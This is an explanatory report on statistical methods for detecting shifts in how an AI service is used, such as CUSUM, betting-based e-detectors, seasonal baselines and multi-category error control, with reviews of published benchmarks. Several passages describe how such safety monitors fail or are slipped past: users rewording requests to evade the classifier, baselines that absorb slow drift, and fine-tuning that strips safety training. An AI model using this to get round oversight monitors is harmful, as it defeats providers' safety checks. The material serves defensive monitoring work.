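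For a given change, either some method has a delay that grows only with the logarithm of the average run length, or every method that meets the early limit has a worst-case delay of at least half the average run length. In the second case, the detector is hardly better than an alarm that goes off at random.

The theorem implies that if the provider cares only about rises to at least 0.11%, a single limit on the delay applies to all of them. If the provider cares about every rise above 0.10%, it can detect each one with enough data and a strict enough false alarm limit, but no single limit on the delay covers them all. For a rise to 0.101%, the classical formula gives a delay of over nine years. With one false alarm a year, chance would usually set off the alarm first, so an alarm would be almost no evidence of a rise.

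In the third case, detection is impossible. A detector that treats every rate up to 0.10% as normal can't detect a doubling from 0.04% to 0.08%, because both rates count as normal. In other examples of this case, a method designed for any one of the changes could detect it, but no single method can detect them all.

The early limit is essential to these results. In one of Ramdas's examples, each observation is an endless row of coin tosses. Before the change, one coin always lands heads, and nobody knows which. After the change, every coin is fair. The detector picks a coin at random and raises the alarm when it lands tails. If it picked the rigged coin, it raises no alarm until after a change or at a very distant deadline. If it picked any other coin, it raises a false alarm after about two observations. The long waits make the average run length as large as the designer likes, and the average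 delay after a real change is at most two observations. Most of the false alarms still come almost at once, even though the detector is excellent by these two usual measures. No test on a fixed number of observations could reliably distinguish data from before the change from data after it.

### What the guarantees cost

A provider with a correct and precise model of normal traffic can often detect a change sooner. Suppose the true normal flagged rate is 0.08% and it rises to 0.12%. A detector designed for exactly that change would take about two days to detect it, by the classical formula. A detector that allows for any baseline up to 0.10% would take about nine days, because half of the rise is within the range it treats as normal. A good simulation of normal traffic may also allow a lower threshold than the guaranteed one, as it does for CUSUM.

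The provider must also choose how much to bet, $\lambda$. Suppose it monitors a risk score between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the average score rises from 0.10 to 0.11. With an average run length of 36.5 million, a bet that starts at the change reaches the threshold after about 900 conversations if $\lambda = 4$, and after about 3,700 if $\lambda = 0.5$. With $\lambda = 9$, the gambler risks so much on each conversation that the losses outweigh the gains, and the bet tends towards ruin even though the average payoff is favourable. All three choices limit false alarms equally well.

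Since nobody knows the size of a rise beforehand, a sensible provider spreads its money over several bets. Shin and colleagues give a formula for how much this adds to the delay limit. At the invented service, preparing for any rise to between 0.11% and 0.20% increases the main part of the limit for a rise to 0.15% from 1.6 days to about 2.1. The provider can also use earlier conversations to set the size of the next bet. But Shin and colleagues warn that the false alarm guarantee generally fails if the provider looks back, picks the bet that did best and counts only that one.

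### How Netflix monitors software releases

Netflix has used anytime-valid tests to check new versions of its software. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes the procedure, known as canary testing. The company gives the new version to a small random group of users and compares their devices with others on the old version. If the new version performs worse, for example by producing more errors, the company stops the release and goes back to the old one. Checking continuously limits the number of people who get a faulty version, but an ordinary significance test used this way would cause many false alarms.

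*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that Netflix's tests have caught bugs and drops in performance before they reached the full release. The tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, and they can stop a release automatically, so developers don't have to watch it. They also compare whole distributions instead of only averages, which helps with problems such as a delay that becomes much longer for a few users while the average hardly changes.

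Anytime-valid methods can adjust for other information about the devices. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* found that this adjustment clearly shortened one Netflix test of how long videos took to start. In *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes*, Lindon and Kallus developed a method for counts of crashes and customer support calls. It gives ranges for the expected total number of events in each group, and for the difference between groups, that remain valid at all times. The number of flagged conversations is a similar kind of count.

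Some companies that test continuously use other methods. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* explains that the company uses a group sequential test, which divides a fixed error limit among planned checks, much as vaccine safety studies do. Some sequential tests suit data that arrive in batches, such as once a day, and others suit a continuous stream. A provider that counts flags only once a day in a study with a fixed end may therefore have little reason to use an anytime-valid test.

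Netflix's problem is also easier than detecting usage drift. Any fault in a new version is present from the moment of release, so a single bet is enough and there is no quiet period in which it loses money. Users on the old version serve as a comparison group, and a busy weekend affects both groups. An AI provider that releases a new model to a random tenth of its users could likewise compare their flagged rate with everyone else's. But when users change their habits on their own, there is no unaffected group for comparison, so the provider has to rely on its baseline.

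## What do seasons, heavy users and hundreds of categories do to the guarantees?

CUSUM and e-detectors limit false alarms only if the baseline is right, and a constant rate of 0.10% is rarely right. What people do with a model changes with the calendar. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use makes up around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Suppose the invented service has the same pattern, and its classifier flags personal conversations five times as often as others. If it averages 100 flags a day over the week, it will average about 93 on weekdays and 117 at weekends. An alarm set to go off above 130 flags a day will then do so about once every five weeks instead of once in nineteen months, nearly always on a Saturday or Sunday.

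School terms move the baseline more slowly. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that US prompts about classwork and homework peak at more than 460 million messages a week during the school year and stay above 180 million in summer. If schoolwork made up 15% of the invented service's traffic in term, fell by the same proportion in summer and never caused a flag, the flagged rate would rise by about a tenth every summer, even with no increase in risky conversations.

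Other changes last only a day or two. On 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They dropped sharply on 16 April.

New users can change the mix of uses at the same time as the seasons do. Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. It attributes this partly to winter breaks and partly to a wave of sign-ups that brought in more casual users. The students will come back after the break, but the casual users may stay, which would be real usage drift. Two snapshots three months apart can't show how much of the change came from each cause.

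### Three ways to handle a moving baseline

A seasonal model compares each conversation with the baseline for its day or hour. The false alarm guarantee still holds if that baseline is correct and the provider sets it before the data arrive. Weekly patterns are easy to learn, since eight weeks of data at the invented service contain about 1,870 weekend flags, enough to estimate the weekend rate to within about 5%. A yearly event such as a tax deadline appears at most once in those eight weeks, so learning yearly patterns takes years, and by then the product and its users will have changed.

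A provider can also compare the risky category with a control category that has the same seasons. Suppose its daily sample has 100 risky conversations and 400 in a harmless control category. If a weekend increases both by a quarter, to 125 and 500, the risky ones are still 20% of the two combined. If only the risky ones increase, to 150, their share rises to 27%. The provider doesn't need to know the size of the weekend effect, but it needs a control that moves in the same way. Coursework would have been a bad control for personal use in Anthropic's data, where personal use rose from 65% to 78% of the two combined partly because students were on holiday.

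The provider can also treat a range of rates as normal, such as anything up to 0.12%. This range includes weekend rates, so the provider doesn't need to model them. It can also leave a gap between the normal range and the smallest rise worth an alarm. Shin and colleagues did this in their basketball example by looking for an average winning margin of more than one point.

The classical formula shows what each method costs when the count rises from 100 to 150 a day and the threshold is 17.4:

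| Method | Evidence gained per day | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Correct seasonal model | 10.8 | 1.6 days |
| Control category with 400 conversations a day | 8.4 | 2.1 days |
| Control category with 100 conversations a day | 5.0 | 3.5 days |
| Any rate up to 0.12% counts as normal | 3.5 | 5 days |

The range is the slowest method and misses any rise that stays inside it. But it relies on the weakest assumptions, so it is a sensible backup for a seasonal model.

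None of these methods deals well with an unexpected news event. If such an event adds 35 flags a day for two days, the CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 150 gains about 9.5, which is enough to cross a threshold of 8.0 but not one of 17.4. The alarm would reflect a real change in the flagged rate, but not usage drift, which has to last.

### Baselines that absorb the drift

Updating the baseline automatically helps it keep up with the seasons, but can also hide a slow rise in risk, as with the 30-day moving average. Suppose the invented service instead resets its baseline each month to the previous month's average, while the flagged rate grows by 2% a month. Chance alone makes one month differ from the next by about 2.6%, so no single month's rise looks unusual. After a year the rate is 27% higher, and the monitor may never have raised an alarm.

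An expanding baseline keeps the old data and adds to it. *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) describes a detector that adds observations to the baseline once they are far enough in the past. This makes the baseline more precise, but if the detector doesn't catch a weak change quickly, data from after the change enters the baseline. Suppose the invented service has 100 normal days, its daily count then rises from 100 flags to 110, and each day joins the baseline after two weeks. A hundred days after the rise, the baseline has reached 104.6, so the apparent rise has shrunk from 10 flags a day to 5.4.

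The fixed baseline that a provider keeps alongside the moving one is most useful with a limit on how far the moving baseline can get from it. For example, the provider could allow monthly updates until they add up to 10%, then require a person to find out why before allowing more. At 2% a month, the updates would reach that limit in the fifth month.

### One person, many conversations

Someone who has one risky conversation is likely to have another. Suppose the provider samples 10,000 users and reads ten conversations from each. If any two conversations from the same user have a correlation of $\rho$, and each user contributes $m$ of them, the variance of the number of flags among $n$ conversations is

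$$np(1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the factor in square brackets is 3.7. At a flagged rate of 0.10%, a correlation of 0.3 means that once the classifier has flagged one of a user's conversations, it has about a 30% chance of flagging any given one of that user's other conversations. The standard deviation of the daily count grows from 10 to about 19, and an alarm set to trigger above 130 flags goes off about every two weeks.

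Drawing conversations at random from all traffic avoids most of this. The invented service samples one conversation in a thousand, so if it draws one from a person who had ten that day, the chance that it draws another is less than 1%. The problem remains for small services that sample much of their traffic, and for very heavy users. One automated account with 50,000 risky conversations a day would add about 50 to the sample, enough to account for the entire rise from 100 to 150.

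Anytime-valid methods don't remove the problem of heavy users, because they still require the chance of a flag, given all the conversations read so far, to stay at or below the baseline. If the provider reads one user's conversations in a row, that chance jumps from 0.10% to about 30% after the first flag. If each flag multiplies the evidence of a shift by 1.5, it adds about 0.405 (the natural log of 1.5) to CUSUM. Starting from zero, 20 flags in a row from a single account would then push CUSUM past a threshold of 8.0, and 43 would push it past 17.4.

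One remedy is to count users instead of conversations. In part of its study of ChatGPT adoption, OpenAI similarly assigns each user one primary language, the one in which they write the most messages. If the provider counts each user with at least one flag, a heavy user can add only one to the total. But the count stays the same if that person goes from one risky conversation a day to twenty, and it can rise just because people use the service more.

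The provider could instead sample one conversation per user. With only 10,000 users, this would give a noisier estimate, with about ten flags a day and a relative standard deviation of 32%, compared with 19% for all 100,000 conversations. But if the provider draws one conversation from each of 100,000 users, it classifies the same number as before and the relative standard deviation falls to 10%. This measures a slightly different rate, since each person has equal weight however much they use the service. The provider can weight the results to recover the rate per conversation, but a few heavy users may then make the estimate noisy again.

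For a survey linked to usage data, Anthropic sampled at most 20 sessions from each respondent. It needed several sessions per person because it wanted to describe individuals. A cap of 20 would be too high for monitoring, because with the same correlation of 0.3, the variance could still be 6.7 times what it would be if the sessions were independent.

A third remedy is to test blocks of data. If each user's conversations form a block, the gambler bets on the share of them that the classifier flags. A user whose ten conversations are all flagged then multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 instead of by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The conversations within a block can depend on each other in any way, but the blocks still have to satisfy the e-detector's condition, which may fail if the same users return every day or if a group of accounts works together. The provider also has to wait for a block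 to end before settling the bet.

When data from different days are correlated, the variance must include those correlations. *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory* (2026) develops anytime-valid methods that do this for data whose distribution may also change over time. The guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they become accurate only as data accumulate, so they offer less protection in the first weeks of monitoring.

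The provider can also set its threshold by simulation. In *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026) limit the chance of at least one false alarm in any window of a chosen length, such as a week. They simulate 1,000 series with no change, record the strongest evidence of a change in each window, and choose a threshold that only 10% or 20% of the series cross. The usual Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests, was too strict because tests on neighbouring days use much of the same data, and it missed more real changes.

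The simulated days in that study are independent, but real days at an AI service are not, because users return. A provider using this method would have to simulate returning users too, perhaps by resampling whole weeks of traffic from a quiet period.

### When the baseline is only an estimate

Even if the normal rate is constant, the provider has to estimate it. Thirty days at 100 flags a day give a standard error of 1.8 flags a day, or 3.5 if the variance is 3.7 times as large. With the larger standard error, the true rate has about a one in thirteen chance of being at least five flags a day above the estimate. An underestimate of five flags a day made the CUSUM designed for a rise to 110 raise a false alarm every 33 days.

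*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes a method that doesn't need a fixed baseline. It uses confidence sequences, the ranges that stay valid however often the provider checks them. The method starts a new sequence at every observation and keeps the old ones running. It raises an alarm when no single rate lies inside every range, because a constant rate can then no longer explain all the data.

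If each sequence has at most a chance $\alpha$ of ever excluding the true rate, the average run length is at least $1/\alpha$. To prove this, Shekhar and Ramdas give each sequence a value of 0 while it contains the true rate and $1/\alpha$ once it excludes that rate. Each value averages at most 1, so their sum is an e-detector. If nothing has changed, the alarm can't go off until at least one sequence has excluded the true rate, which brings the sum to at least $1/\alpha$. The method can be run without knowing the true rate, which is used only in the proof.

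The method needs valid confidence sequences, but these can allow for dependent data. The same researchers' earlier method, in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, also ran sequences backwards in time, which usually requires independent observations. It guaranteed only about half the average run length.

The rate also has to be constant before the change, so a provider can't apply the method directly to a count with a weekly cycle. The provider could instead use weekly totals, or the risky share relative to a control category.

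Finally, the method needs enough history before the change. Suppose the invented service is set up for an average run length of a year, with bets spread evenly over rates up to 1%. After 30 days at 100 flags a day, the first range extends up to about 113 a day, and the method would detect a rise to 150 in roughly four days. After a week, the range extends to about 127, and detection takes about eleven days. After one day, it extends to about 180, so a rise to 150 would probably never set off the alarm, because a constant rate between 150 and 180 could explain both periods.

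Prior knowledge can replace some of this history. If the provider is sure the normal count is at most 105, it can rule out higher values for the normal count from the start, and detecting a rise to 150 then takes about two and a half days even with no history.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* describes a method that also needs no fixed baseline and can detect a fall as well as a rise. One version handles data in which the chance of an event depends on whether the previous observation was an event, so it would suit a stream in which a flag is more likely right after another flag.

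After an alarm, the provider needs a new baseline. When Martin and colleagues applied their method to smartphone data from 41 adolescents and young adults, they began a new 14-day baseline period after each detection. Doing this for an AI service would make the higher rate the new baseline, so someone should decide whether that rate is acceptable before monitoring resumes.

### Hundreds of categories

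If a provider monitors 500 categories of use separately, and each monitor raises one false alarm a year, staff will get about 1.4 false alarms a day. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) studies how to limit such errors when a monitor reports which streams have changed. The family-wise error rate is the chance that a report contains at least one false detection, and the per-family error rate is the expected number of false detections. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported streams that haven't changed, with an empty report counting as zero.

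No monitor with a finite average run length can keep the false discovery rate below 100% under every rule for when to stop. If nothing ever changes, someone who stops at the first alarm will eventually get one, and every change reported at that point will be false, even if the average wait is ten years.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore divide the error by the expected monitoring time and call the worst-case ratio "error over patience". If this ratio is at most $\alpha$, anyone who monitors for an expected time of at most $B$ has an error of at most $\alpha B$. To keep the false discovery rate at or below 5% over 30 days (3 million sampled conversations), the invented service would set $\alpha$ to 0.05 / 3,000,000, or one in 60 million. This setting also guarantees that the first alarm takes at least 600 days on average when no category has changed.

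They give two procedures for $K$ streams, each with its own e-detector. The e-d-Bonferroni procedure reports every stream whose e-detector reaches $K/\alpha$, which limits the expected number of false detections. The e-d-BH procedure is named after the Benjamini–Hochberg method and limits the false discovery rate. It finds the largest number $r$ for which at least $r$ streams have reached

$$\frac{K}{\alpha r}$$

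and reports the $r$ streams with the most evidence. With 500 categories, a single changed category needs a log evidence of 24.1, compared with 17.9 if it were the only one being monitored, so detection takes about a third longer. If 20 categories change together, each needs only 21.1.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested the procedures on 100 simulated streams over 400 steps, with a permitted error of 5%. In some runs, 10 or 50 of the streams changed at step 101:

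| Method | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changed | Steps to identify 80% of 10 changed streams | Steps to identify 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors, with no adjustment for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |

They also tested an older procedure that limits the false discovery rate at each fixed step. When they checked it at steps chosen in advance, the rate was about 5%, as intended. But when nothing had changed and they stopped at the first alarm, the rate was 91%. Staff normally look at a monitor because it has gone off, so a guarantee for fixed times is not enough.

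Neither procedure requires the streams to be independent. The classifier can put one conversation under both "fraud" and "impersonation" without breaking the guarantee. But each e-detector must remain valid for someone who can see all the streams, and this fails if one stream predicts another. If fraud flags normally surge a few hours after impersonation flags, the chance of a fraud flag rises above its baseline during those surges, even if the fraud rate is at its baseline on average. Someone who chooses when to stop by watching both streams could then get more false alarms than the guarantee allows. The provider can fix this by including the other stream in the fraud baseline or setting that baseline high enough to cover the surges.

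Splitting the flags into many categories also leaves fewer in each, so modest rises take longer to detect, and no correction removes this delay. If 100 flags a day are divided evenly among 500 categories, each gets one flag every five days. The classical formula gives a detection time of about three years for a 50% rise in one category. But if a category jumped from 0.2 flags a day to 5, a detector designed for that change would find it in about two days. The total would rise only from 100 to about 105, which would take about five months to detect. Narrow categories are therefore good for finding new uses that grow many times over, and broad ones are better for finding modest rises in common uses.

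If the provider only needs to know that something has changed, it can add up the evidence from all the e-detectors and raise one alarm when the sum reaches $K/\alpha$. Several categories with moderate evidence can then trigger the alarm together. In the simulations, other methods that combine evidence this way usually raised the alarm sooner than methods that had to identify the changed streams, but staff would still have to find where the change occurred.

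### When users react to enforcement

The methods so far assume users don't know about the monitoring. But a provider that bans accounts or refuses more requests gives users a reason to change what they do. Some stop, some move to another service and some describe the same request in different words. All three responses can lower the flagged rate, but only stopping necessarily lowers the total risk.

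Suppose stricter enforcement at the invented service affects the 50 risky conversations in the daily sample. Users stop having 10 of them, take 15 to another service and reword 10 so that the classifier catches only 30% of those. The other 15 continue as before. The classifier now makes about 16 or 17 correct flags a day instead of 45, so total flags fall from 100 to about 72. Correct flags fall by 63%, but risky conversations fall by half on the service and by only a fifth across both services.

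The flagged rate could also fall because harmless users have left. People with legitimate questions about medicines or computer security may get tired of refusals and stop using the model. If they account for many of the false flags, the rate will drop without any reduction in risk.

Enforcement also makes the old baseline outdated, because a later rise from 72 flags back to 100 would look normal against it even if every extra flag were correct. The provider should record the date of each enforcement change and estimate a new baseline afterwards, while keeping the old one for comparison. It can estimate how much rewording has reduced the classifier's sensitivity by having people label a random sample that includes unflagged conversations, but it can't tell from its own data how many people took their risky requests elsewhere.

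## How well have drift monitors worked on language-model data?

Monitors have quickly detected large, sudden changes that researchers built into their test data. There is much less evidence on how well they detect a rare use growing slowly among real users, which is the change a provider is more likely to face. Most experiments also tested for related changes, such as changes in wording, in a model's error rate or in the model itself, rather than for changes in usage.

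### A sudden switch to harmful prompts

Leong's benchmark has 800 test cases, made up of 20 random repetitions of each combination of four safety classifiers, five kinds of change and two window sizes. Each classifier gives a prompt a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. In each test case, the classifier scored 500 harmless prompts and then 300 from a different collection, and the monitor had to detect the switch using only the scores.

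The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. It keeps the first $w$ scores as a fixed reference and compares them with the latest $w$ scores, known as a sliding window. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the share of reference scores at or below $x$, and $F_w(x)$ the same share in the window. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_x \lvert F_w(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x) \rvert$$

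If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60% of the window's scores are, $D$ is at least 0.35. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams with no change, recorded the largest $D$ in each, and chose a value that about 3% of these maxima would exceed.

The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 cases. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the switch and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream with no change. It succeeded in 694 cases, or 86.8%, and the other 106 failed because of false alarms. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. With the two small classifiers, the alarm came about 28 to 35 prompts after a switch to reworded harmful prompts, compared with 70 to 86 with the two large ones.

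This was an easy test, because the prompts went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful at a single point. In a window of 100, each new prompt would add 0.01 to $D$ if every new score were higher than every old one. One of Leong's thresholds was 0.292, so about 30 new prompts would reach it.

At the invented service, the flagged share rises from 0.10% to 0.15%, which changes $D$ by about 0.0005. Even with a perfectly known reference, a standard KS test at the 5% level would need a window of about 7.4 million conversations to detect this change. Collecting that many samples would take 74 days, while a CUSUM on the flags detects the rise in less than a day. The KS test is slow because it gives a gap among the rare high scores the same weight as a gap in the middle of the range, where chance produces much larger gaps.

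Some of the five changes were not really changes in use. In one, Leong hid harmful passages in long harmless texts, but the software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so the classifiers read only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples. These cases set off the alarm too, so the monitor was largely detecting input drift. Another change, which Leong labels "temporal", used prompts from public collections of attempts to get around safeguards. Leong inserted them at a fixed point, and they were not necessarily newer than the reference prompts.

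### Why the false alarm rate doesn't last

False alarm rates ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier, but these figures apply to streams of only 500 prompts. $D$ can cross the threshold in each new window, and no bound like Ville's inequality limits the overall chance of a false alarm. If a provider accepted a 3% chance of a false alarm per 500 prompts, the invented service, which samples 100,000 prompts a day, would get about six false alarms a day. Leong also drew the streams for setting and checking the threshold from the same pool of prompts, so the measured rates are not an independent check.

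In the mixed-traffic test, Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibration brought it down to 2.6%. Creative writing was the main cause of the increase. One classifier scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe. Leong removed those, but the rest still had an unusual pattern of scores. A provider can't remove such prompts from its traffic, and false alarms could increase again if creative writing became more popular after the recalibration.

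In simulation, CUSUM did better than KS on smaller changes. When only part of the traffic changed, KS with a window of 100 detected the change at least 80% of the time only once 20% of prompts were of the new kind. CUSUM reached that detection rate at 4%, with a delay of about 930 prompts. At 12%, CUSUM took 88 prompts, while KS took 1,421 and detected only 55% of the changes. But even 4% is 80 times the rise of 0.05 percentage points at the invented service. Every detector also started at the moment of the change, so none had to recover from a quiet period.

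It isn't clear that CUSUM would keep this advantage on realistic traffic. In one run with mixed prompts, its false alarm rate rose to 100%, but in another it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong did not find out why the runs differed and does not claim that CUSUM is robust.

### Did betting tests do better?

In Leong's first betting test, an imaginary gambler bets that the average score has risen or fallen, and the test raises an alarm when the gambler has 20 times the original stake. It detected all 120 changes in a smaller set of cases and raised no false alarms on 40 unchanged streams. With only 40 streams, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 8.8%.

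The guarantee also requires the provider to know the normal average, which Leong estimated from 500 scores. In a simulation, the false alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the true average and between 1.0% and 4.5% with an estimated one. These rates are all within the intended 5%, but 4.5% leaves little safety margin.

On the streams Leong tested, having more baseline data made a bigger difference than the choice of test. An earlier version of Leong's paper reported that the betting test was better than KS at detecting weak changes. When 30% of prompts changed, the betting test detected 10 cases out of 10 and KS detected 4. But the betting test had 500 baseline scores and KS had 100. Leong withdrew the claim because KS, when also given 500, detected all 10 cases and took 72 prompts on average, compared with 123 for the betting test.

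The other betting method, a conformal test martingale, uses only the rank of each new score among the reference scores. The more extreme the rank, the smaller the number $p$, which lies between 0 and 1. The payoff is

$$0.3\,p^{-0.7}$$

If every rank is equally likely, a bet returns about the stake on average. A score in the middle of the reference range returns about 0.3 times the stake, while a score more extreme than all 500 reference scores returns about 14 times the stake. The method keeps 50 bets running, each started one prompt after the previous one, and raises an alarm when any of them has grown a thousandfold.

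This method had false alarm rates of at most 1% for all four classifiers, without a separate threshold for each. However, the argument for its guarantee covers only 50 prompts and relies on a step that Leong did not prove. The method also missed many changes, detecting only 57% to 77% of sudden switches with the two large classifiers. When harmful prompts grew gradually to 20% of the stream, it detected 13% of cases with one of the large classifiers, compared with 97% for KS.

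Leong credits Prinster and colleagues (2025) with a more flexible version that weights the reference data so that the monitor can adapt to new inputs while still checking for a change. Good weights can be hard to obtain. Leong tried a related method that learns the weights from the difference between old and new prompts. For three of the four classifiers, it gave every reference prompt the same minimum weight, so the adjustment had almost no effect. This happened because each prompt's embedding contained so many numbers that the old and new prompts were perfectly separable. Reducing the embeddings to 32 numbers fixed the problem for both large classifiers on the one kind of change that Leong fully tested.

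### Monitoring errors with a few human labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test monitors a model's errors instead of a classifier's scores. It calculates an upper bound $U_0$ on the model's original error rate and a lower bound $L_t$ on its average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The lower bound is anytime-valid, so if the average error rate never exceeds the original rate by more than $\epsilon$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' chances of being wrong.

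The method needs correct labels, so people usually have to check the answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses prediction-powered estimation to combine a few human labels with many machine labels. The guarantee still holds when the machine labels are inaccurate, but the alarm can be delayed.

In the question-answering experiment with alarms at around steps 500 and 530, each step had one example with a correct label and 15 with only machine labels. How much the machine labels helped depended on the model that supplied them. With GPT-4.1, the alarm came at step 461 on average, but with a small open model it came at step 528, barely earlier than with no machine labels. When the method learned how far to rely on the machine labels, these averages fell to 450 and 509. The researchers normally allowed a 25% total probability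 of a false alarm, which is lenient for an alarm that might lead a company to withdraw a model.

They also monitored a version of MedGemma, a medical language model, that received medical questions at first and then gradually more questions from another field. They describe the results as consistent with the main experiment, in which adding machine labels shortened the delay. Of these experiments, this one is closest to usage drift because the mix of questions changed gradually while the model stayed the same.

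But the monitor measured wrong answers, not risky use. If the new questions had been easy, there would have been no rise in errors to trigger an alarm. Some dangerous uses could even lower the error rate, because a correct answer to a dangerous question does not count as an error.

A provider could instead count each risky conversation as an error, and the guarantee would still hold. But the method tracks the average since monitoring began, so a rise takes longer to show after a long quiet period. Suppose the invented service applies the method to the flagged rate, with a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points. If the rate rises from 0.10% to 0.15% after 100 quiet days, the average doesn't pass 0.11% for another 25 days. After a quiet year, passing it takes 91 days. Until then, the method treats the data as normal, so any alarm would count as false.

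Detecting an increase in a rare risk also takes many human labels. If the true rate rose from 0.05% to 0.106%, even an ideal test that used only human labels would need about 12,700 labels, on average, to reach 20-to-1 evidence of the increase. Staff who read 500 conversations a day would take about 25 days to label that many.

### General drift and drift in harmful content

An older approach looks for any change in the text. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Fiddler AI, a monitoring company, had used for 18 months. The system sorts the embeddings of baseline text into clusters, assigns new text to the nearest cluster, and measures how much each cluster's share of the text has changed. More clusters made the system more sensitive, but the benefit levelled off at between six and ten.

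Using so few clusters could easily hide a rare use. Suppose the invented service has ten equal clusters and the 50 extra flagged conversations all fall into one. That cluster's share rises from 10% to about 10.05%, which is only half a standard deviation of its normal daily chance variation. The same 50 conversations raise the count of flagged conversations by five standard deviations.

Xin and colleagues built DriftGuard to monitor general change and harmful content separately. It compares a new batch of comments with a reference batch on several measures, including the classifier's uncertainty, and triggers an update of the classifier if any measure crosses its threshold. They tested it on the later comments from Civil Comments and on DynaHate, a collection of hate-speech examples that people wrote to be hard for classifiers:

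| Measure | Needs human labels? | Change on Civil Comments | Change on DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in text | No | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Share of identity attacks | Yes | +0.033 (alarm) | Not available |
| Classifier's uncertainty | No | +0.007 | +0.219 (alarm) |
| Average predicted toxicity | No | −0.001 | +0.141 (alarm) |
| Share predicted toxic | No | −0.001 | +0.165 (alarm) |
| Share toxic but missed | Yes | +0.012 (alarm) | +0.131 (alarm) |

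On Civil Comments, only the measures that needed human labels raised an alarm. A provider that relied on the classifier's output would have missed the rise in identity attacks. That rise was a real change in what people wrote over time, so it resembles usage drift.

The DynaHate result is less informative about drift, because the reference comments came from a different dataset. The switch was abrupt, as in Leong's benchmark, but it didn't set off the text measure at its threshold of 0.30, which was probably too high.

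Xin and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and report no false alarm rate, but their figures allow a rough estimate for one measure. On Civil Comments, toxic comments that the classifier missed made up 6.5% of the reference batch and 7.7% of the later batch of 6,500 comments. If the reference batch was the same size, chance alone would push the difference past the threshold of 0.5 percentage points in about 13% of comparisons. The actual rise was 2.7 standard errors, so it was probably real. But a provider that used this threshold to compare new batches every day would get frequent false alarms.

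### Detecting a changed model

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, asked whether a model has changed, not whether its users have. Their test gives the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and scores each reply for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network $\phi$ learns from earlier replies which scores are more typical of the original model. For a new prompt with scores $b$ from the original and $b'$ from the current model, the payoff of a bet is

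$$1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')$$

If both models produce the same distribution of scores, the last two terms cancel on average and the bet is fair. The alarm goes off when the bettor's money reaches 20 times the initial stake, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. Another version divides the payoff by $e^{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ sets how large a difference the user will tolerate.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training. For one, Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs. When the model had not changed, the test raised an alarm within 4,000 prompts in fewer than 5% of runs.

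A provider could use the same test on usage labels by replacing the two replies with a conversation from the baseline period and one from today, and the scores with the usage classifier's labels. The bet would still be fair if nothing had changed, because the two conversations don't need to be related. With the best bet size, the test would detect a rise from 0.10% to 0.15% after about 60,000 pairs. This is a little over twice as many conversations from today's traffic as Wald's test needs, because the baseline is a sample instead of a known rate.

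The change would weaken the test in other ways. Conversations from different dates can differ because of the season or the day of the week, a problem that doesn't arise when both models receive the same prompts. The provider would also need a fresh baseline conversation for every pair, because reusing old ones can break the guarantee. If the rise might come late, the provider would have to keep starting new bets, as an e-detector does. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as hidden behaviour that rarely appears in general testing. A rare risky use poses a similar problem.

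Newer tests of whether a model has changed cost less to run. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2026) describes a test that requests a single token and checks the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a company has quietly substituted a different version of a model. Neither test detects usage drift, but both could help rule out other causes of a rise in flagged use. For example, if a provider's usage classifier runs on another company's model, such a test could show whether that model changed just before the flagged rate rose.

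### Tests on real conversations over time

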